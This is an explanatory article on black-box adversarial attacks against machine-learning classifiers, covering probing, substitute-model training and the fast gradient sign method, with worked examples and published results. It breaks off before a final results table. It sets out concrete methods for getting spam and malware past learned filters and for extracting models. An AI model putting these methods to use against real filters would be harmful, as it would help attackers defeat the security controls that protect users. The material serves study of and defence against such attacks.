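# Black-box attacks on machine-learning models: probing, copying and modifying inputs

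## The attacker's position: access, knowledge and goal

In a black-box attack on a machine-learning model, someone who cannot look inside the model tries to make it err. The model under attack, called the target model, might run on a company's server or in a mail gateway. The attacker cannot see its parameters, which are the numbers it computes with, or the training data used to set them. The attacker can observe only the model's behaviour, and sometimes very little of it.

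The best-known attack from this position has three steps: probing, copying and modifying. The attacker first probes the target by sending it inputs and recording the answers; one input together with its answer is a query. The attacker then uses the recorded queries to train a substitute model (also called a "surrogate" or "shadow model") that imitates the target. Because the attacker can read every parameter of this copy, they can calculate a small change to an input that makes the copy err. They then send the changed input to the target in the hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target as well.

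Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, carried out this sequence against models hosted by three companies, which gave them only the label for each input. Attackers can also skip steps. They can train a copy without querying the target if they collect data similar to the target's training data, or search for a harmful input on the target itself if they can send enough queries.

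People were evading learned filters well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. Interest rose steeply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks for image recognition misclassified pictures with changes a person could hardly see. They called these pictures adversarial examples, a term still used for inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them while they keep their meaning or function.

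### A filter with two features

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. A malware detector, for instance, takes a program and returns "benign" or "malicious". A much smaller classifier is enough to show the working parts. Take a filter that measures two features of an incoming item, a and b, and computes the score

2a + b − 3.

The filter blocks an item when its score is above zero and lets it through otherwise. Its parameters are the weights 2 and 1 and the constant −3. An item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 scores 2(1.5) + 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. Suppose this decision is correct, but the sender wants the item to get through.

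The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes. Here it is the straight line 2a + b = 3. For an image classifier, it is a curved surface in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. In both cases, the attacker tries to move an input across the boundary without changing it much.

The loss is a number for how wrong the model's output is on an example whose correct class is known. It is small when the model gives the correct class high confidence and grows as that confidence falls. A common formula, the logistic function, turns the filter's score of 0.5 into a confidence of about 62% that the item should be blocked, which gives a loss of about 0.47. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each quantity being varied. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them in steps that lower the loss. An attacker can instead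 hold the parameters fixed and calculate how the loss responds to changes in the input. For the blocked item, that gradient is about (−0.76, −0.38), so lowering either feature raises the loss, and lowering feature a raises it twice as fast as lowering the other.

### What the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released this taxonomy in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. It treats generative systems separately from predictive ones, which include classifiers.

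Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker alters an input so that the finished model errs. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker alters the data, or in some variants the model itself, so that the resulting model errs. In the small filter, evasion changes the item while the parameters stay at 2, 1 and −3. A poisoner adds training examples that change the parameters. If those examples moved the constant from −3 to −3.6, the unaltered item would score −0.1 and pass.

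Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into integrity violations, availability breakdowns and privacy compromises. An integrity violation makes the model produce predictions that suit the attacker, and Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, add that the system otherwise keeps working normally. An availability breakdown disrupts the service for its legitimate users. The evasion attacks discussed here are integrity violations, but poisoning can cause either kind of harm. A poisoned mail filter might let one sender through, or it might block so much ordinary mail that its owner has to switch it off. Vassilev and colleagues class model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers, as a privacy compromise, and Biggio and Roli note that an attacker who lacks knowledge can use such an attack to gain more. Copying a model is therefore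 an attack in its own right, even when the copy is only a tool for evasion.

The attacker may want any wrong answer or one in particular. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), write both conditions down. Let f be the target, x an input whose true class is c(x), and δ the change. An untargeted attack needs

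f(x + δ) ≠ c(x),

and a targeted attack needs f(x + δ) = t for a class t that the attacker has picked. With two classes these amount to the same thing. With a thousand classes the targeted version is a far narrower demand. The word is a trap, however. Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users, and speak of "error-specific" attacks when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The NIST taxonomy has both usages: a targeted evasion attack aims at a chosen class, while "targeted poisoning" changes the prediction on a few chosen samples.

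Both conditions come with a limit on δ, called the perturbation budget ε. Most work on images measures the change with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to a single number. The max norm takes the largest change to any single feature, so ε = 0.2 lets every feature move by up to 0.2. Other norms lead to other attacks. If the sender of the blocked item had to change as few features as possible, the best plan would be to lower a alone by slightly more than 0.25, because a has the larger weight. The early spam attacks worked this way, changing the words with the largest weights first. For malware, the limit is that the altered program must still run and do its damage.

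All of this assumes that the attacker's goal is a labelling error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the field as an abstract game between attacker and defender, and warns that the game may be missing something important about a system's security if the attacker has an easier route to the real goal. For example, a sender who can reach the recipient through a channel that the filter does not cover does not need adversarial examples.

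### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its designers chose before training). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study such attackers because they represent the worst case. A defence that fails against weaker attackers will also fail against a white-box attacker.

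Demontis and colleagues, like Biggio and Roli before them, divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data (D), the features (X), the learning algorithm (f) and the learned parameters (w). A white-box attacker knows all four.

| Part of the knowledge | In the small filter | The black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, D | the items and verdicts from which the designers fitted the filter | lacks it, but may collect similar data |
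| Features, X | the fact that the filter looks at a and b | often knows them, at least roughly |
| Learning algorithm, f | a weighted sum, fitted by lowering a loss | lacks it, and picks a plausible one for the copy |
| Parameters, w | 2, 1 and −3 | lacks them, and estimates stand-ins by training the copy |

Regarding the second row, Biggio and Roli object when people describe black-box attacks as needing no knowledge at all, and I think the evidence they give supports their objection.

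An attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so knows roughly what data its designers trained it on. The designers of a network that tells animals apart, for example, will have trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes to an input the model can detect. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. Adding code that never executes to a program will neither change that detector's output nor give the attacker any information.

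Papers also use "black-box" to describe different attackers. Demontis and colleagues mean one who knows the target's features but not its data or algorithm, and cannot query it. They write this as (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where the hats mark the attacker's own substitutes. *Wild Patterns* uses the same four symbols for grey-box attacks, although Biggio and Roli co-wrote both papers. Papernot and colleagues mean an attacker who can query the target but lacks a large training set. Readers therefore need to know which attacker each paper assumes before they can compare "black-box" success rates.

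### What the attacker can ask

An attacker with label access sees only the class that the target returns. Score access also reveals the confidence in each class. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacks decision-based and score-based. The small filter, for example, returns "block" whether an item scores 0.5 or 50. Unlike the score, this label doesn't show how close the item is to the boundary. Suya and colleagues add a middle case, common in commercial services, where the model returns confidences for only the few most likely classes.

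The number of queries an attacker can make matters as much as the detail of the answers. This number, the query budget, is how many queries the attacker can make before cost, rate limits or detection stops them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude across a machine-learning pipeline, grades interaction on a scale that runs from no access to a single attempt, then k attempts, then unlimited querying. An attacker gets a single attempt when their malware encounters a detector on someone else's machine, and can make unlimited queries when running the model locally.

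Current papers fall at different points on that scale. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) assumes that the attacker has full access to one or more substitutes and makes no queries to the target while preparing the input. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes that the attacker can see the labels the target outputs, but not its scores, gradients, parameters, architecture or training data, and has fixed query and perturbation budgets. It also makes the modest assumption that the attacker has at least one example that the target already assigns to the desired class.

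Attackers also differ in the data they already have. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks by query access, the detail of the model's answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, though they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Their survey stops in 2023, so later work may have filled the gap, but much of the older evidence concerns attackers with either better data or none.

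### The fast gradient sign method

Suppose for a moment that the attacker can see everything. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, looked for the change that raises the loss most when no feature may move by more than ε. If the loss is close to a straight slope around the input, the answer is to push every feature the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

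x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the input, y is its correct class, θ is the parameters and J is the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is written ∇ₓ J, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, which discards the size of each entry.

For the blocked item the gradient was (−0.76, −0.38), so the signs are (−1, −1). With ε = 0.2 the method moves (1.5, 0.5) to (1.3, 0.3). The new score is 2.6 + 0.3 − 3 = −0.1, so the filter lets the item pass. The score fell by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary. Any ε above 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17, would have worked.

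The more features a model has, the less an attacker needs to change each one, because many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, with n features and weights of average size m, changing each feature by ε moves the score by εmn. In the filter, that is 0.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.6. With a thousand features and weights of the same average size, the score would move just as far at ε = 0.0004.

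On a linear model such as the filter or logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it in white-box attacks. Their logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% at ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Neural networks are not linear, but the method worked on them too. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

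Why it works on neural networks is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues took its success as evidence that such networks behave almost linearly around their inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea by tracing how networks behave along the line from an input to its altered version. The two points lay in different linear regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. This result counts heavily against the explanation but doesn't change the measured error rates.

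A black-box attacker cannot apply the formula directly, because it requires the gradient, which depends on the model's parameters. For the filter, the formula requires only the signs of two weights, but the attacker cannot see even those. If the attacker moves each feature by 0.2 in a random direction, the score will be 1.1, 0.7, 0.3 or −0.1, and only one of these passes. The average is 0.5, the item's original score. Adding features does not make guessing more effective, because random changes tend to cancel out. The attacker therefore has to learn the signs from the target's answers or from a copy of the model.

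## Probing the target

An attacker can work out the signs of the small filter's weights from its outputs. To make useful queries, the attacker first needs to know what form of input the target accepts, what labels it can return, and whether it returns a score with each label. They also need one or two valid inputs to start from.

The attacker knows what task the target performs, and can usually work out the form of the input from that. It is harder to guess which features the model measures. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) assume that the attacker knows the number, type and range of the features from publications, case studies of similar systems or educated guessing. Their example is a test that uses mouse speed and click time to distinguish people from bots. An attacker could guess that click time matters and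 try values across the normal range of human reaction times to see which ones pass.

Some targets never state a label, so the attacker has to infer it from what happens next. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, describe a spammer who opens an account on the mail system under attack and sends test messages to it to see which are accepted. This is label access, which according to Papernot and colleagues is more common than score access. If the small filter returned its raw score, an attacker could work out every parameter from three queries, whereas an attacker with only labels has to search. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) score −3, −1 and −2, so the constant is −3 and the weights are 2 and 1.

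Sethi and Kantardzic suggest getting the starting inputs, or seeds, from a comparable application, from random sampling or, for spam, from messages in the attacker's own inbox.

### Lowd and Meek's question

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that the target accepts and that is close to the one the attacker wanted to send. They give the attacker label access, knowledge of the features, one blocked input and one accepted input. Closeness is a cost,

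cost(x′) = c₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + cₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|,

where x is the input the attacker would ideally send, x′ is the altered version and each c is the price of changing one feature by one unit. For a spammer, removing the product's name would have a high price because it spoils the advertisement. The attacker wants the accepted input with the lowest cost, or one nearly as cheap. Lowd and Meek call the task feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes the number of features.

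For a linear classifier with continuous features, they proved that it is feasible and that the attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. Their algorithm starts at the blocked input and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted input until the classifier's answer flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a non-zero weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature to bring the input close to the boundary and measures how much each other feature must change to flip the answer. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed.

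The small filter allows a simpler version. With b at zero, the filter accepts a = 1 and blocks a = 2, so the boundary lies between them. Querying the midpoint shows which half of the interval contains the boundary, and each further query halves the interval again. After 10 of these queries, the boundary is located at a = 1.5 to within 1/1024, or about 0.001. With a at zero, the filter accepts b = 1 and b = 2 but blocks b = 4, and 11 halvings locate the boundary at b = 3 to the same precision. The whole search takes 26 queries.

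One feature on its own reaches the boundary at 1.5 and the other at 3, so their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Both weights are positive, because raising either feature leads to a block. The attacker cannot learn the scale of the weights, because a filter that computed 4a + 2b − 6 would make the same decisions. The attacker now knows the whole boundary, including the signs that the fast gradient sign method needs.

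To find the change with the smallest total penalty, Lowd and Meek divide each feature's weight by the penalty per unit of change, then alter only the feature with the highest result. For the blocked item (1.5, 0.5), that feature is a when the penalties are equal. If the penalty for a is three times that for b, lowering b by slightly more than 0.5 gives a smaller total penalty than changing a.

### Words in a spam filter

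Halving an interval requires features that can take intermediate values. Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, make the problem much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that with such features, even determining whether a given feature can ever change a linear classifier's answer is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

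Without learning all the weights, the attacker can still find a small set of changes that gets spam past the filter. When all word changes count equally, Lowd and Meek start from an accepted message and work back towards the spam. They undo a change, or replace two changes with one, whenever the filter would still accept the result. When neither step is possible any more, the message differs from the spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes.

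They tested an optimised version on two linear filters (a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model), both trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages using almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could add or remove only words from a fixed list. Each row below covers 1,000 runs. The "ratio" is the number of changes divided by the lowest possible number.

| Filter | Word list | Median changes | Median ratio | Median queries | Most queries |
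|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

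The messages were close to optimal, and even the worst had only 50% more changes than the minimum. The attacker did not need to know which words mattered most, since a random list worked about as well as a list of common ones. But the number of queries is a serious obstacle. At one test message a minute, disguising a single spam message takes about six days with 9,000 queries and about six months with 261,000. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse and that an attacker who knew the domain could use far fewer queries.

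These figures also leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum-entropy runs that failed at the start because the attacker found no single word that flipped the answer. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of starting messages would usually fix this.

### Curved boundaries

A straight boundary in n dimensions has only n + 1 parameters, so about one search per feature is enough to find it. On a curved boundary, the crossing point along one line doesn't determine where the boundary lies elsewhere.

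An attacker cannot query the target with every possible input because there are too many. Papernot and colleagues note that an input with M components, each of which can take K values, has K^M possible versions. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 components with 256 values each, which gives about 10^1888 images. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be about 10^236.

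Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes avoid the problem by searching for an accepted input without mapping the boundary. Their simplest method works when the blocked region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two blocked points stays inside the region. Linear filters satisfy this condition. An anomaly detector that accepts only inputs inside a sphere does not, because a line between two blocked points can pass through the sphere. For detectors like this, whose accepted region is convex, they give a randomised method whose query count grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features.

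The attacker starts again from the blocked item (1.5, 0.5), with changes to both features counting equally. Changing one feature at a time by 0.2 in each direction gives four queries: (1.3, 0.5), (1.7, 0.5), (1.5, 0.3) and (1.5, 0.7). The filter blocks all four. These points are the corners of a diamond that contains every item within a total change of 0.2, and because the blocked region is convex, the filter must block the whole diamond. A change of 0.3 succeeds at (1.2, 0.5), so the smallest total change that gets past the filter is between 0.2 and 0.3. The attacker can keep narrowing this range without working out the filter's weights.

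With n features the diamond has 2n corners, so each round takes at most 2n queries. For a thousand features, an attacker who already knew that the lowest cost was between 0.01 and 1 could come within 1% of it in nine rounds, using at most 18,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster variant and prove that in the worst case any method needs at least n queries.

The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures the size of a change to an input. If the measure is straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a sphere, which has no corners to check, and the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. Copying a general convex boundary also takes exponentially many queries. There is usually no reason to expect either region to be convex for a neural network, so the guarantee does not apply.

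### Seed, explore, exploit

Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attacker who wants many different inputs that the target labels legitimate, none of which has to be close to a particular malicious input. Their attack, Seed-Explore-Exploit, has three phases. The attacker finds a first accepted input, uses the query budget to learn about the region around it, and then produces a large batch of attack inputs.

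Their simplest version, the anchor-points attack, does not train a copy of the target. In the exploration phase, the attacker repeatedly picks an input that the target has already accepted, adds random noise to every feature and sends the result. If the target accepts it, the attacker keeps it as a new anchor point. The size of the noise depends on how well the search is going:

R = (R_max − R_min) × (share of probes accepted so far) + R_min.

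With R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.5, an attacker whose probes have been accepted half the time uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. When more probes fail, the search stays closer to points known to work.

In the exploitation phase, the attacker picks two anchor points, adds a little noise to each and takes a random point on the line between them. On the small filter, (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) both pass, and so does every point between them, because the accepted region lies on one side of a straight line. If the boundary is curved, a point between two accepted points may be blocked, and the attacker uses that point without first testing it on the target.

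Sethi and Kantardzic tested the attack on ten two-class datasets with 8 to 61 features, all scaled from 0 to 1. Seven were standard research datasets on subjects such as credit and diabetes. The other three covered spam, network intrusion and the detection of bots by their mouse movements. The attacker had 1,000 queries for exploration and then generated 2,000 attack inputs. Finding the seeds by random sampling took 3 to 50 further queries on average, depending on the dataset.

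The table shows the mean share of attack inputs that each type of target labelled legitimate across the ten datasets, along with the weakest result.

| Target model | Mean evasion rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 98% | 93% (spam) |
| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 89% (digits) |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93% | 48% (spam) |
| Random forest | 90% | 62% (theorem proving) |
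| Decision tree | 83% | 8% (spam) |

They also trained models for the three security datasets on Google's cloud prediction service, which did not disclose what type of model it used. The attack evaded these models at least 99% of the time.

The rates are high, but "evasion" here only means that the target labelled an input legitimate. Nobody checked whether the feature values accepted by the spam filter corresponded to a message that someone could write and that would still work as spam. Most of these inputs therefore cannot be counted as adversarial examples, if that term means altered inputs that keep their meaning or function. The task was also very easy on some datasets. On the cancer, sonar and chemistry data, the target accepted at least 98% of the exploratory probes, even though the noise had grown to almost half of each feature's range, so almost any point near the seed would have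 worked. The spam and diabetes data are a better test because about half of the probes failed there, and the attack still evaded the linear targets 93% and 98% of the time.

Sethi and Kantardzic attribute the decision tree's 8% result to its reliance on a few key features, which random noise spread over all 57 features tended to miss. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018), a shorter account of the same experiments, suggests that decision trees may be more resistant to such attacks in general, but leaves the question open.

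Another weakness of anchor-point attacks is that their inputs cluster around the anchors. In a simulation, a blacklist that also caught near-matches of earlier attack inputs stopped about 45% of new attack inputs on average. Adding more noise spreads the inputs out, but fewer of them get through.

### What probing takes for granted

All these methods assume that the target stays the same between the probing and the attack. Lowd and Meek ask whether what an attacker learns about a filter remains useful after its owner retrains it. Small modifications are especially likely to fail after retraining, because they move the item only just across the boundary. If the sender lowers *a* from 1.5 to 1.24, the item scores −0.02 and passes. If the owner then moves the constant from −3 to −2.9, the same item scores 0.08 and the filter blocks it. A sender who expects retraining has to make a larger change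 than the one the search finds.

The methods also assume that every answer is correct. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts a = 1.75 in the search along a. The search discards the half that contains the boundary, and every later answer, although correct, moves the estimate closer to 1.75. The attacker then concludes that lowering a by 0.05 is enough to get the item through, when it would still score 0.4. Repeating each query helps if the errors are random, but not if the target gives the same wrong answer every time. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a theoretical result by Vorobeychik and Li that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier that can be efficiently learned. When the defender randomises the answers, the attacker's success depends on how the answers are randomised.

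Whether an attacker can make enough queries depends as much on the target as on the method. Sending a thousand queries may be easy with a paid prediction service but impossible with malware that gets a single attempt. Large numbers of queries can also reveal the attacker. Nelson and colleagues note that a search centred on the item the attacker wants to send makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, though they set this problem aside in their analysis.

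Finally, the seeds have to resemble the inputs that the target was built for. Random points were good enough for Sethi and Kantardzic's datasets, which had at most 61 features. But when Papernot and colleagues queried neural networks with random noise, the substitutes they trained on the answers failed to learn, probably because noise does not look like the inputs the target normally receives. They had to start from a small set of realistic examples, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and generate further queries from those.

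## Training a substitute from the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues use the partly trained substitute to choose which inputs to send the target. The attacker trains a rough substitute on a few labelled examples, calculates which changes to those examples affect the substitute's output, and sends the changed versions to the target. The attacker then trains a better substitute with the help of the target's answers and uses it to choose the next batch.

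Earlier attacks that used a copy of the target usually relied on a labelled dataset that the attacker had collected. Collecting one takes a lot of work when the target has learned from tens of thousands of examples. Papernot and colleagues avoided most of this work by getting the labels from the target. They released their paper in 2016 and published it at a conference in 2017.

### The training loop

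The procedure has two preparatory steps and three that repeat.

1. The attacker collects a small set of realistic inputs, the seeds.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture for the substitute. Knowing the task is usually enough for this. For images, a standard choice is a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over the picture.
3. The attacker sends the target every input that has no label yet and records the class it returns.
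4. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. The attacker makes an altered version of every input in the set, adds these versions to the set and goes back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker stops training the substitute and applies a white-box method to it, such as the fast gradient sign method. The attacker then sends the resulting altered inputs to the target.

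Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how fast the substitute's confidence in each class changes as each feature of the input changes. For a digit classifier with ten classes and 784 pixels, it has 10 rows and 784 columns. The attacker takes the row for the class that the target gave the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every feature by a fixed step in the direction of its sign:

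S_(ρ+1) = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ.

Here S_ρ is the set of inputs in round ρ, F is the substitute, Õ(x) is the target's label for x, and J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the row of the Jacobian for that label. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The final "∪ S_ρ" keeps the old inputs alongside the new ones. This calculation requires no queries to the target, because the Jacobian is computed from the attacker's own model.

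The idea is that an attacker learns most from labels where the target's output is changing. The attacker cannot see where this happens, so they use the substitute's slopes to guess. Starting from real examples also avoids the problem with random noise, because an image of a 7 with every pixel moved by 0.1 is still close to the 7s that the target has to recognise.

### Reversing the step

The small filter from earlier, which blocks an item when 2a + b − 3 is above zero, shows a weakness in the formula. Suppose the attacker has a rough substitute with two positive weights. Raising either feature of the blocked item (1.5, 0.5) makes the substitute more confident in "block", so both signs are positive and the next query is (1.6, 0.6). The filter scores it 0.8 and blocks it. The attacker learns very little because the step moved the item away from the boundary.

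A step of −0.1 gives (1.4, 0.4), which scores 0.2. A second step gives (1.3, 0.3), which scores −0.1 and passes. The attacker now has a blocked item and an accepted item close together, with the boundary between them.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper, reverse the step at regular intervals:

λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 3, the value they used, the first three rounds step forwards, the next three step backwards, and so on. They found that this made the substitute agree with the target more often. Their tentative explanation is that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values outside the permitted range, so the attacker has to clip them back to the limit. Another possible reason is that, as in the filter, only the backward steps approach the boundary. The geometry is more complicated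 in a network with ten classes, but a small forward step still generally makes the substitute more confident of its current label.

### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the set, so n seeds become n · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. The attacker keeps the earlier labels and queries the target only for the new ones, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. A hundred seeds grow to 6,400 inputs after six rounds. The target in the main digit experiment was trained on about 50,000 labelled images, so the copy needed roughly an eighth as many labels.

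Doubling soon becomes unaffordable, however. After ten rounds, the same hundred seeds would require 102,400 queries, about twice the size of the target's own training set. To prevent this, the companion paper adds reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker doubles the set as before for the first σ rounds. In each later round, the attacker draws κ inputs from the set and makes altered versions of those alone. The total becomes

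n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ).

Starting from 100 seeds, three doubling rounds followed by seven rounds of 400 new inputs each require 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries, instead of 102,400 if all ten rounds doubled the set.

To draw 400 inputs from 800, the sampling method first selects inputs 1 to 400, then goes through the rest in order. Input 401 replaces one of the selected inputs, chosen at random, with probability 400/401. This probability falls with each input, to 400/800 for the last. Every input therefore has a one-in-two chance of being in the final sample. An attacker who already has the whole list could use any other fair draw.

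Querying the target usually costs little money. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, report that one commercial image classifier cost at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 6,400 queries would cost about $9 and 102,400 about $240. A limit on the number of queries, or the risk of detection, may matter more to the attacker than the price.

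Papernot and colleagues tested both refinements on five kinds of digit classifier they trained themselves. The table shows fidelity near the end of the ten rounds. Fidelity is the share of test images that a neural-network substitute labeled the same way as the target.

| Target | Basic method | With reversed steps | With reversed steps and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78% | 89% | 83% |
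| Logistic regression | 82% | 89% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Decision tree | 63% | 61% | 49% |

Papernot and colleagues say that substitutes trained with both refinements still do better than those trained with the basic method, but in their results this holds for only three of the five targets. Fidelity fell slightly for the support vector machine and by 14 points for the decision tree. Even so, a loss of two or three points is small compared with a cut of more than 96% in queries. They suggest that decision trees are hard to copy because their output has no slopes. A tree's output jumps whenever a feature crosses a threshold, and a smooth network approximates such jumps badly.

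The substitute does not have to be a neural network. Logistic regression also worked. Its fidelity was usually lower but stopped improving by about 1,600 queries, so an attacker who can make few queries might prefer it. Support vector machines made poor substitutes. One matched 80% of another support vector machine's answers but only 12% of a neural network's, which is hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

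### Handwritten digits and traffic signs

For the main test, Papernot and colleagues used MetaMind, a company that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded the training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had a classifier that MetaMind measured as 94.97% accurate.

They trained two substitutes. One started from 150 images in MNIST's test set, which the target had not seen. The other started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad, to check that the attack did not depend on seeds from the same collection as the target's training data. The table shows the accuracy of each substitute on MNIST test images.

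| Rounds of new points | Substitute from MNIST seeds | Substitute from hand-drawn seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| 2 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| 4 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 6 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

Both substitutes classify digits poorly, but the attacks that Papernot and colleagues built with them were effective. They altered all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. The second substitute was 14 points less accurate, but its attack success rate was less than 6 points lower, so the test with hand-drawn digits addresses the concern about overlapping data fairly well.

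The wrong answers were concentrated on a few digits. At ε = 0.25, the target classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as ε grew it labelled most images of any digit as a 4 or an 8. This is enough for an attacker who wants any error, but it gives little control over which error occurs.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier they had trained on 35,000 colour photographs of 43 kinds of German sign. Since these images have 3,072 values instead of 784, the team used more seeds. Two substitutes started from 1,000 images and reached 71.42% accuracy, while a third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. By the doubling rule, six rounds would take 64,000 queries starting from 1,000 images and 32,000 starting from 500. At ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 64.24% to 69.03% of the altered signs, depending on the substitute. It misclassified those made with the least accurate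 substitute about as often as those made with the other two, or more often.

Small changes worked better on the signs than on the digits. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of values in each sign image, since the same ε adds up to more change overall. They had also divided the sign images, but not the digit images, by their standard deviation, so an ε of 0.3 probably does not mean the same amount of change in both experiments.

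### Which settings matter

To avoid sending more queries to MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues trained another digit classifier on their own machine and tested variations of the attack on it. They tried nine architectures for the substitute, all at ε = 0.4. When the substitute had the same architecture as the target, the target misclassified 76% of the altered images. The rate was 61% to 66% with five other convolutional designs, and 43% to 54% with three designs that had no convolutional layers.

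They conclude from this that the choice of architecture has a limited effect. That seems to understate the effect at ε = 0.4, where the worst architecture succeeds less than three-fifths as often as the best. The gap narrows with larger changes, and the success rates of the eight architectures that differ from the target's eventually level off between 72% and 80%. An attacker who knows that the target classifies images would also probably include convolutional layers.

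The size of the change, ε, made a much greater difference. With the best-matched substitute, the target misclassified 22.35% of the images at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Tripling the step λ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced these rates to 10.82% and 82.07%. Training the substitute for more rounds after its accuracy had stopped improving added between 3% and 9% when ε was 0.3 or less, and nothing when ε was larger.

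Another attack changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of every pixel by a little. Changing about 56 pixels (7%) as far as the scale allows fooled the target 14.70% of the time on average across the substitutes. Changing about 224 pixels raised this to 55.53%. For the same total change, neither attack was consistently better.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also offered services that trained classifiers on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST digits to both and got back classifiers with accuracies of 92.17% and 92%. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression as substitutes for each classifier, starting from 100 seeds. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered test images at ε = 0.3.

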